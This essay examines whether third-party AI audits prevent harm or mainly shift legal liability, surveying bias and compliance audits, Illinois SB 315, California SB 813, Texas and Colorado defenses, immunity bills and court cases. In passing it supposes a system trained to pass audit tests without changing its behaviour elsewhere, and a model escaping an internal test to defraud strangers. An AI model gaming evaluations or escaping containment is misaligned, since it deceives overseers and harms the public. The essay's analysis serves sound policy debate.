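# Do Third-Party AI Audits Reduce Harm or Mainly Shift Legal Blame?

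## What is a third-party AI audit, and how could it reduce harm or shift blame?

In a third-party AI audit, a body outside the company that developed an AI system examines the system or the company against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Outside auditors have long checked company accounts, and independent laboratories test food and household goods, but the practice is new in AI. It began with academics and campaigners who tested software for bias, usually without the maker's help. New York City now requires bias audits of hiring software, the European Union requires audits of the largest online platforms, and newer laws extend the idea to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

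Third-party AI audits are meant to prevent injuries, but they may mostly prevent lawsuits. A company that can produce a clean report after an accident is in a stronger position with courts, regulators and customers, whether or not the report was any good.

### Who counts as an outside auditor

Researchers disagree about how independent an auditor must be. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, require only that auditors work separately from the engineers, so a team employed by the developer can qualify. Such an internal review can be thorough because employees can see nearly everything, but the developer chooses what they test and who reads the result. Hiring an outside firm reduces that control but doesn't always end it, because the developer often picks and pays the firm. For that reason, Birhane and colleagues class any auditor under contract to the company it audits as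 "internal". Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, calls the same arrangement a second-party audit.

Laws that require an "independent" audit typically refer to audits by hired firms, so the useful definition of "third-party" is a broad one that also includes uninvited critics. Hired firms get data but have a client to please, while academics and journalists can publish freely but struggle to get data and risk retaliation.

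An evaluation is narrower than an audit because it only measures what a system does or can do. Suppose an evaluation finds that a model answers 30 percent of a set of questions about dangerous pathogens. It becomes part of an audit when someone asks whether the developer had promised to keep that figure below 20 percent.

A government inspector can often demand documents and order repairs, while a private auditor has only the access its contract grants. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want private firms to do most of the auditing under public supervision, because governments have trouble hiring and keeping experts. The distinction is less clear in practice, since the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are public bodies that test models before release with the developers' cooperation.

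### Bias, compliance and dangerous capabilities

A statistical bias audit compares how software treats different groups of people. The usual measure in hiring is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.70. In American practice, a ratio under 0.80 is a warning sign. Outside hiring, the Dutch nonprofit Algorithm Audit did a bias audit of how DUO, the state student-finance agency, chose which students to investigate for grant fraud.

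A compliance audit checks whether a company did what a law or its own published policy requires. The auditor reads records and reviews procedures, and may never test a model. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, an independent auditor must regularly check whether each very large platform applies its content moderation policies.

The newest kind of audit examines whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a network, and whether the developer's safeguards would hold. Anthropic, a frontier developer, argued in a February 2026 risk report that catastrophic risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. The nonprofit METR drew on non-public material from the company for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that the report did not adequately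 support that claim.

METR was judging an argument there. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck calls this kind of work "evidence analysis", distinguishes it from "fact generation", such as running the tests, and doubts that one organization should do both. An analyst who reaches a favorable conclusion may have taken most of the underlying facts from the developer.

### From a fault to fewer injuries

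For an audit to reduce harm directly, the auditor has to find a fault and report it to someone with the power to act. The developer then has to change something, and the change has to prevent injuries. If each of these four steps had a 70% chance of succeeding once the previous one had succeeded, all four would succeed about a quarter of the time.

Whether an audit finds a fault depends on the auditor's access and the audit's criteria. Most outside evaluators of frontier models see only what ordinary users see, according to Brundage and colleagues, and developers often update a system after the test without inviting the evaluators back. Weak criteria are a separate problem. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied five audit reports on software that American forensic laboratories use to match DNA samples. All five could pass as compliant with the governing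 standard, ASB 018. The standard's drafters wanted audits to restrict the use of the software wherever it failed, but none of the five did so. The standard uses verbs like "address" and "consider", which let a laboratory comply with little or no testing. The laboratories were auditing their own use of the software, so the study isn't evidence about whether outside auditors are honest, but even an honest outsider applying the same standard could pass the same software.

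A finding then has to reach someone who can act on it. Under a confidential contract, it may reach only the client, and a published report may reach only people who can do nothing with it. In April 2026, Anthropic changed its safety policy to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This involves people other than management, though how the trustees would respond to a bad review is a separate question.

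The third step looks like the weakest. Groves writes that developers "do not necessarily take action" on audit results, and New York City's law requires employers to publish their results but not to fix or drop a biased tool. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by other auditors, and found that concrete consequences such as recalls, redesigns or new rules were fairly uncommon. Academics seldom have power over the organizations they audit, so the result may understate what an auditor with legal backing could achieve. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, finds that nearly every stated goal of AI assessment assumes institutions will somehow respond, and that people disagree sharply about what would make them do so. Apollo Research, which audits AI systems itself, argues in *Theories of Change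 for AI Auditing* that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them.

Developers sometimes respond without it. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts that IBM released more diverse training data and improved its algorithms after the 2018 Gender Shades study exposed bias in commercial face-analysis systems.

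Even when an audit leads to a real change in a system, that change may not prevent harm. A developer can train the system to do well on the audit's tests without changing how it behaves elsewhere. A hiring tool that looks fair in the laboratory can also produce unfair results when a deployer, the organization using it on other people, applies it in a way nobody tested.

The Dutch student-grant case shows most of the chain, though in an unusual order. Journalists reported in June 2023 that students from ethnic minorities were accused of fraud noticeably more often than others. The education minister stopped the algorithm and commissioned the consulting firm PwC, which concluded that the system had led indirectly to discrimination, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). The timeline in *DUO CUB* lists a parallel investigation by Algorithm Audit on DUO's behalf. Firm figures became available only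 when the national statistics office supplied data on students' origins. Students of non-European descent had received more inspection visits even where the fraud risk was low, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The government then allocated €61 million to refund about 10,000 people, according to DutchNews.nl's *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024). It later set aside €80 million for compensation of up to €2,000 each, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*.

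The press found the fault, and the minister acted before the auditors had reported. The auditors added proof, which helped place blame on the agency. Most private developers don't answer to a minister, and few auditors can get help from a national statistics office.

Audits may also reduce harm without finding any faults, because a developer that expects an outside examination has a reason to be careful beforehand. Both Apollo Research and Brundage and colleagues expect this effect. It is plausible but hard to observe, because faults avoided this way never appear in a report.

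### What the law of negligence asks

Many injury claims against companies rest on negligence, the part of the law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. If a chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a common drug and she is injured, she can win damages from the developer by showing that it owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her injury. The law requires reasonable care, meaning the caution a sensible company would have shown in the same position, rather than perfect safety. A developer that took reasonable care will usually win, however bad the injury, and the patient bears the loss.

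Lawmakers can make such a lawsuit easier for the developer to win. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court starts by assuming that the developer took reasonable care, for example, because it passed an audit. The patient can still win, but she must produce evidence to overturn that assumption, and much of that evidence is in the developer's files. Under an affirmative defense, the patient proves her claim as before, but the developer escapes some or all liability if it proves certain facts of its own, such as that it followed a named standard.

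"Safe harbor" is a looser term for any rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Legislators can write one as a presumption or an affirmative defense, so readers can't infer much from the label alone about how strong the protection is.

### Four ways an audit can move blame

Even without a special statute, a developer can offer an audit report in court as evidence of reasonable care. Brundage and colleagues count this among the benefits of audits, since an audit documents, before anything goes wrong, that a company followed recognized and independent practice. But the report can also hurt the developer. If it contains a warning the developer ignored, it is some of the strongest evidence the patient could have. That gives a company worried about liability a reason to commission a narrow audit.

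A statute can go further and give a company that passes an audit a presumption in its favor, a defense or a safe harbor. A judge may then have less room to question the audit's quality.

Audits can also shift responsibility to the auditor. A developer's natural defense is that it relied on experts, which may persuade the public even if it fails in court. This shift can leave an injured person worse off, because a small testing organization could not pay for a large accident and may have limited its liability by contract.

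Finally, audits can shift blame outside the courtroom. A regulator short of staff may leave audited companies alone, and a hospital may stop running its own tests on a product that has passed an audit. Shared audits are supposed to save buyers this work, which is sensible if the audits are sound, but buyers often cannot tell whether they are. An auditor may read confidential material and publish only the conclusion. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering" but stresses that the term is not a criticism. The practice protects trade secrets, but readers have to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence.

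*AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022) is the best-known statement of the worry about "audit-washing", which, like greenwashing, lends credibility to something that does not deserve it, in this case by auditing an AI system. Goodman and Trehu called it "fanciful at this stage" to expect algorithm audits to work like established financial audits, because nobody had settled what the word "audit" covered or what standards applied. They warned that AI auditing could turn into audit-washing without clearer specifications and more independent auditors. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues surveyed audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation and similarly concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable, and that much depends on the design of the institutions around them. Both papers predate New York City's audits,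 so they are forecasts about badly designed schemes and leave open how a well-designed one would perform.

Shifting blame is sometimes legitimate. Negligence law is meant to spare people who were careful, so it is appropriate for an accurate audit to help a careful developer win a negligence case. The problems are false passes, where an audit wrongly concludes that a system meets a standard, and standards so low that meeting them means little.

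### Telling the two effects apart

A single audit can both reduce harm and shift blame. Suppose an auditor finds ten faults in a medical chatbot, the developer repairs nine, and injuries fall by half. The tenth fault then harms a patient, whose lawsuit is harder to win because the developer uses the audit report in its defense.

The most direct way to test whether audits reduce harm is to compare wrongful rejections, injuries or security breaches at audited companies with those at similar companies without audits. The comparison is misleading if careful companies are more likely to volunteer for audits. It also can't show whether audits prevent catastrophes, because there are too few to compare.

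Changes that developers make after an audit's findings are easier to trace, provided someone publishes both the finding and the change. Counting only these changes leaves out problems that developers fix in anticipation of an audit, and wrongly attributes to the auditor repairs that developers would have made anyway.

Measuring the rate of false passes requires a backcheck, in which a second inspector re-examines a sample of audited systems to see whether the first reported truthfully. Many false passes combined with strong legal protection would be the clearest sign that audits mainly shift blame. A low rate is less conclusive, because the DNA audits that Jin and colleagues examined met their standard, and a backcheck against that standard would have found nothing wrong.

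Court records show how judges treat an audit when a party relies on it. Forensic laboratories already cite compliance with the ASB 018 standard to get DNA results before juries, and in *U.S. v. Anderson* the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favor of admission. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, however, federal courts held laboratories to the limits of their own validation studies, excluding results because the samples fell outside the range where those studies had shown that the software performed acceptably. These rulings concern what a jury may hear, not who pays for an injury. Most injury suits settle, so many audits that influence a payout will never appear in a judgment.

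## What legal protection does an audit give an AI developer today?

As of December 2026, passing an audit gives an American AI developer very little formal protection against injury claims. None of the main AI laws frees a developer from liability because an auditor approved its system. An audit report is still ordinary evidence of care, as it was before these laws. Some state laws give stronger defenses to companies that test their systems or follow a recognized standard, but these defenses mostly apply when a state official sues. The strongest protections exist only in bills, and the most far-reaching of those bills don't require an audit.

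### Audits that bring no protection

The weakest arrangement is a voluntary accord between the White House and six AI companies. It launched on September 29, 2026, when the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on its first deadlines on December 3.

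Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. These dates do not include a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

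The accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord isn't a law, so a company that misses the December deadline only breaks a promise to the government. Meeting the deadline gives the company no legal defense, because a voluntary pledge can't change what an injured person has to prove. The company could still mention the auditor in court as a sign of care, but hiring one proves little until the auditor has reported something.

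Illinois requires audits, also without offering developers anything in return. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The audit requirement covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. From January 1, 2028, these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which documents their procedures for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, for example because a model helped someone build a biological weapon.

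The first annual audit is due in the same year, and law firms differ on what the auditor must check. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Cooley (2026) both describe an audit of compliance with the whole act. But the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of compliance only with Section 10, as DLA Piper's summary reflects. That section contains the framework, the transparency report for each new model and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report safety incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so in principle a developer could fail to report an incident and still pass the audit.

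The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviation, recommend any improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out the framework. The report must also disclose the auditor's methods, the kinds of information reviewed, and the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Because each developer writes its own framework, the audit mainly compares the company's conduct with its own promises. An auditor could truthfully report substantial compliance with a framework whose thresholds are too high to catch much.

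The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although the act does not identify any for AI.

### What Illinois officials can see, and what they can do with it

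Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions in the published copy as far as those concerns allow.

Under the statute, the developer sends a redacted copy of the audit report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and officials who ask for access also get the report "with redactions." DLA Piper likewise finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version. Cooley's summary says the developer provides "the audit report" to the state but doesn't mention redactions, which could leave the impression that officials receive everything.

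One clause of the act complicates this reading by exempting from public-records requests "any unredacted version of the third party audit report" that the agency or the attorney general holds. Legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes have one, perhaps because a developer volunteered it or the attorney general obtained it during a lawsuit, but they created no routine way for officials to get it. The act does require the developer to keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the report should still exist if a court orders the developer to produce it.

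Only the attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit is a violation, as is failing to follow one's own framework. A critical audit is not itself a violation, but it may document one. For the smallest company the audit requirement covers, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum first penalty is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The other uses of a bad report probably matter more to a developer than the fine.

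Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in investigations, enforcement actions or litigation. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer skipped a security check its framework promised, and thieves then steal the model and use it to shut down a hospital network. The attorney general could use the finding to seek a penalty for violating the framework. Patients hurt in the shutdown cannot sue under the act, but they could sue for negligence and use the same finding to show that the developer knew about the weakness. The act does not bar such claims, since its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

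Developers have ways to limit this exposure. Cooley suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications between lawyers and clients out of court. A developer could hardly claim privilege over a report it has to publish, but it might be able to claim it for preparatory material. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the audit requirement takes effect, which would let a developer find and fix problems early. If lawyers run this audit, the developer may also be able to keep the first list of problems private.

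A clean audit report gives a developer no presumption, affirmative defense or safe harbor against an injury claim. It may help indirectly if the developer is accused of falsely saying that it follows its framework. The ban on misleading statements excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the developer could point to an auditor who had agreed that it was following the framework. The report would help much less against a claim by a patient injured by a chatbot's bad dosage advice, because an audit of catastrophic-risk procedures has almost no bearing on that mistake.

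The act also lets a developer comply by meeting federal requirements instead, if state officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent. The federal document must require third-party audits at least substantially as strict as Illinois's, so the White House accord, which requires nothing, would probably not qualify.

### Federal audit bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license private auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Every large frontier developer would have to retain an IVO, which would report to the center and could refer violations to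 the attorney general.

The draft would require a broader audit than Illinois does. An IVO would judge whether the developer's framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, as well as whether the developer had followed it. Violations of the framework and reporting rules could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day, so the total for a long-running violation would soon exceed the most Illinois could charge.

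Trahan's summary lists no defense for a developer that passes an audit, but it does list immunity for IVOs against claims over losses from models they have audited. For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, which could include Illinois's audit requirement. The draft expressly preserves "common law remedies", which include negligence suits. An injured person could therefore still sue the developer, but not its auditor.

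Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest AI companies submit their models to independent audits. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, the first time the company had backed a federal audit mandate. Both measures remain proposals. DLA Piper notes that Virginia has ordered a study of whether an IVO system would be feasible.

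### California's SB 813

California came closer than any other state to giving certified developers a real advantage in court. Its SB 813 originally offered them near-immunity, but 17 months of amendments reduced that protection to one sentence about evidence before the bill became law.

The March 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, would have had the state attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", or MROs, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone, its certification would have been "an affirmative defense to liability" unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this "near total immunity" and read it as covering companies that deployed a certified system as well as the developer. The patient who received bad dosage advice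 could therefore have lost her case against both the developer and the hospital that offered her the chatbot, even if she proved that both had been careless.

The bill's sponsor, Fathom, was an outside group that promoted the bill and hoped to become an MRO. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill over vague criteria such as "heightened care", and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed it for taking away injured people's claims.

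McNerney accepted a weaker version at the committee's hearing on April 29, 2025, which protected only the developer and replaced the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption. By May the text gave a certified developer a presumption that it had "exercised reasonable care", according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A plaintiff could rebut this with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption.

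A plaintiff could have overcome that presumption much more easily than the affirmative defense. California law has a weaker kind of presumption, which only requires the other side to produce some evidence against it, and a stronger kind, which requires the other side to prove the opposite. The bill's wording resembles the weaker kind. A patient with an expert witness and a few damaging internal emails could probably have overcome the presumption and continued the case as if it didn't exist. The protection would have mattered most against people who sued with little evidence, including those with good claims.

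The Appropriations Committee held the bill on May 23, 2025, according to BillTrack50. McNerney revived it in January 2026 without the presumption. The new version would have created a state commission to designate IVOs, the new name for the certifiers. *SB 813* (2026), by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, lists no legal benefit for certified developers in its summary of the bill, though its fiscal note still mentions the presumption, apparently a leftover from 2025. TechNet, a technology trade association that had also opposed the 2025 version, complained that the new scheme lacked "clear incentives".

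By June, a more elaborate version of the bill would have the commission write minimum standards for compliance with state law and "advanced" standards for systems that went well beyond it. IVOs would specialize in the advanced standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of that version, in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), includes no rule on how courts should treat an audit. The committee also noted that California had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI, despite numerous attempts. One such attempt was an earlier draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, which would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year.

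Over the summer, legislators dropped the commission and added the sentence about evidence. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37–0 on August 30, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. In a suit claiming that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

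An audit is "relevant" if it bears on something the court has to decide, which is the basic condition for admitting any evidence. Because the audit is "not conclusive", the court can still find the developer careless. The patient has no presumption to overcome, and the burden of proof does not change. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025 that judges could already consider whether a company complied with industry standards or reasonable safety practices. The new sentence probably does little more than save the developer an argument about whether the jury may hear of the audit. Other rules of evidence, such as the limits on hearsay, could still keep the report itself out.

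The sentence can also help plaintiffs, because it refers to the fact that an audit took place and not to the result. A plaintiff can rely on a damning audit as easily as a developer can rely on a favorable one. The sentence also gives no extra weight to an audit by a designated IVO. A developer that declines an audit faces no automatic penalty, since the law does not establish liability "solely for failure to comply" with a standard.

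The sentence applies to very little for now. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to develop its criteria for IVOs and identify existing standards. Until the agency does this, developers can't know which audits will qualify.

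California's rules on hiring software treat testing similarly but specify more of what courts can consider. The state's Civil Rights Council amended its employment regulations, effective October 1, 2025. Under the amended rules, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim or defense. A court can consider the quality, scope and recency of the testing, its results, and the employer's response to them.

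These details make it harder to use an audit as a defense. If an employer commissioned a bias audit, learned that a tool advanced women at 0.70 times the rate of men, and kept using the tool, the audit would be evidence for the plaintiff. The regulations don't require outside testing, so a careful internal study could count for more than a superficial external one. The regulations also matter in private lawsuits, because job applicants can sue on their own under California's employment discrimination law.

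### Defenses for testing and recognized standards

Colorado and Texas wrote stronger protections into their AI laws, though neither state made an outside audit a condition for receiving them. Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about them, such as hiring. A developer that met the act's specific duties, mostly documentation and disclosure, received a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care.

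The Colorado act also gave an affirmative defense to a company that found a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or an internal review, and then cured it. The company also had to follow a recognized framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Colorado legislators, under pressure to rewrite the act, postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, so these clauses matter more as a model for other drafters than as a proven defense.

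The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or intentionally discriminating against them. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through testing, including adversarial testing, or through feedback from someone else. It also has a defense if it finds the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognized framework.

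An outside audit could satisfy the Texas defense because it is one form of testing, but so could a test by the company's own staff. Unusually, the defense rewards a company for finding a fault, while most proposals to protect audited companies reward a clean result. A Texas developer facing the attorney general would want an auditor's report that identified the violation. A report that missed it would not help with the defense, so the developer has some reason to want a thorough audit.

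But the protection covers only a small part of a developer's legal risk. The attorney general enforces the Texas act, and individuals cannot sue under it. The Colorado act worked the same way. The defenses in both acts apply only to claims under those acts. If the chatbot patient sued for negligence, the developer could offer its testing record only as ordinary evidence.

### Immunity for publishing documents

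Two bills would have given developers much stronger protection with much less outside scrutiny. Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which the legislature considered in the same session as SB 315, would have offered the broader protection. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol before release.

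The developer would therefore not have been liable for ordinary carelessness. No outsider had to verify the documents. The protocol had to summarize "whether and how" the developer would use third parties to assess risks, so a developer could presumably have written that it would not use any. The developer could also have redacted trade secrets and other proprietary information.

A developer that already had a similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements under the European Union's AI Act, or by signing an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The federal agreement would at least have exposed the models to outside testing, but the developer didn't have to do well on the tests.

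The immunity applied only to "critical harms," defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model's own conduct that would be criminal in a human. A developer could therefore have claimed immunity if its carelessness contributed to 120 such deaths, but not if it killed one person.

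The bill went to a Senate committee on February 18, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). OpenAI endorsed it in April. Experts told Fortune (2026) that month that it was unlikely to pass, and Anthropic was supporting a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable for certain harms to children. OpenAI changed its position in May, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote in testimony to the Illinois Senate, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (quoted in Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and Illinois ended up with mandatory audits and no liability shield.

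The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is narrower. It would protect a developer from civil claims when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its system to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical documents describing the model and the instructions that shape its behavior, and keep them current. The developer would lose the protection for recklessness or deliberate misconduct. The idea is that a trained professional who understands a tool's limits should be responsible for relying on it. If the patient got her dangerous dose from a doctor who had consulted the chatbot, she would have to seek compensation mainly from the doctor.

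SB 3444 and the RISE Act both treat publishing documents as sufficient evidence of responsible conduct. SB 813's abandoned presumption, by contrast, would have applied only if an outside body had certified the system, and a plaintiff could have rebutted it by showing carelessness. Under either immunity bill, a plaintiff with excellent proof of ordinary carelessness could still lose. Whether immunity makes developers less careful is a separate question, but publishing these documents would have given them more legal protection than any audit can today.

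### What courts have done so far

No American court appears to have relied on a third-party audit to decide an injury or discrimination claim against an AI company. The best-known case in which an audit might matter is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. Derek Mobley, who says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its applicant-screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

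Judge Rita Lin let much of the case proceed in July 2024, reasoning that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools. In May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. Neither ruling depended on an audit, because the first concerned whether Workday could be a defendant and the second concerned whether the applicants' claims were similar enough to handle together.

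An audit could matter if the court considers whether the tools screened out older applicants at a higher rate. A favorable audit would give Workday figures to set against the plaintiffs'. The plaintiffs could then ask which employers' data the auditor used, whether the tools had changed since the audit, and whether the audit examined age. A bias audit limited to race and sex would not address the age claim.

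The closest guide so far is the two criminal rulings that held laboratories to the limits of their own validation studies of DNA-matching software. If judges in civil cases take the same approach, an audit will count in a developer's favor only to the extent that it examined the kind of use that caused the injury.

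## When would legal protection make a developer less careful?

Legal protection makes a developer less careful when it removes most of the developer's liability for injuries and doesn't require real precautions. A partial cut in damages is less dangerous than immunity because a developer that still pays some damages saves money by preventing injuries. In the main dispute over SB 813, a California bill that initially offered near-immunity to certified developers, supporters expected developers to accept stricter standards in return for protection, while opponents expected them to do the minimum that certification required.

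### The case for offering protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes such a trade in detail. Ball wrote it while he was a fellow at Fathom, SB 813's sponsor. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards and audit each participating developer once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be immune from injury and property claims when someone else misused their models. If a criminal used a certified model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer.

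A developer would lose the immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also stay liable for its own use of a model, for instance if a model escaped an internal test and began defrauding strangers. A patient who asked a chatbot an ordinary question and was told to take a dangerous dose could probably still sue, since she hadn't misused the chatbot.

Because the scheme is voluntary, developers could leave it and risk ordinary liability in court if the private bodies demanded too much. Ball sees this as a check on overregulation.

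Supporters also argue that private standards can change faster than statutes. Several laws and bills define frontier models by technical thresholds, and Ball notes that many of these would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were at the frontier but got much of their ability from a later stage of training. A private body could revise such a threshold without waiting for a legislature. In *Private Governance*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast about SB 813, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman proposed that government set the safety outcomes while competing private certifiers write the detailed rules. But the speed advantage begins only after government approves the certifiers, and California's agency has until 2028 to decide on its criteria.

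Ball's other main argument is that uncertain liability deters useful products. Without legislation, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would set the first standards, one unusual case at a time, and a single bad ruling could set the industry back. He cites the 1980s, when makers of vaccines, airplanes and other products struggled to get insurance because nobody could predict what courts would award. The precedent is real, but AI developers have kept releasing models despite the uncertainty, and a clear legal standard would reduce that uncertainty without giving anyone immunity. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* favored limited protection for developers that could document a genuine effort to meet independent standards, and warned legislators to take care in choosing who judged that effort.

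Ball compares AI to the telephone network. People defrauded by phone can't sue the phone company, because telephones have so many uses that no company could pay for every misuse. A machine that can reason can be misused in even more ways, so almost any harm might count as foreseeable.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, it supports immunity only when paired with strict oversight, since many of the industries with this protection are, as Ball acknowledges, among the most heavily regulated in America. Second, an AI developer can do more about misuse than a phone company can. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards developers should take primary responsibility for, although he notes that this is often infeasible once a developer has released a model for others to run themselves.

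*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed a similar system, except that every frontier developer would have to join by hiring a licensed private regulator. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. The government would set a goal, such as high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make biological weapons, and license regulators that could show they achieved it. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and would lose their licenses if they fell short of the goal.

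Mandatory audits don't need a liability shield, because developers don't have to be persuaded to take part. Legislators need to offer protection only if they can't or won't require audits. A coalition of California advocacy groups made the same point in opposing SB 813, telling legislators that the best option was simply to regulate AI like other potentially dangerous products. Illinois has since required audits without offering a shield.

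### The case against protection

Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, described how legal protection can make companies less careful. He compared corporate compliance programs to insurance, which gives people less reason to avoid the loss it covers, a problem economists call moral hazard. In Laufer's account, some companies buy just enough compliance to shift blame for crimes onto "wayward" employees, and then have less reason to prevent those crimes. Senior managers may keep demanding results that are hard to achieve legally while ignoring how their staff achieve them, which Laufer calls "winking". Programs meant to reduce crime may therefore increase it, which is the paradox in the paper's title.

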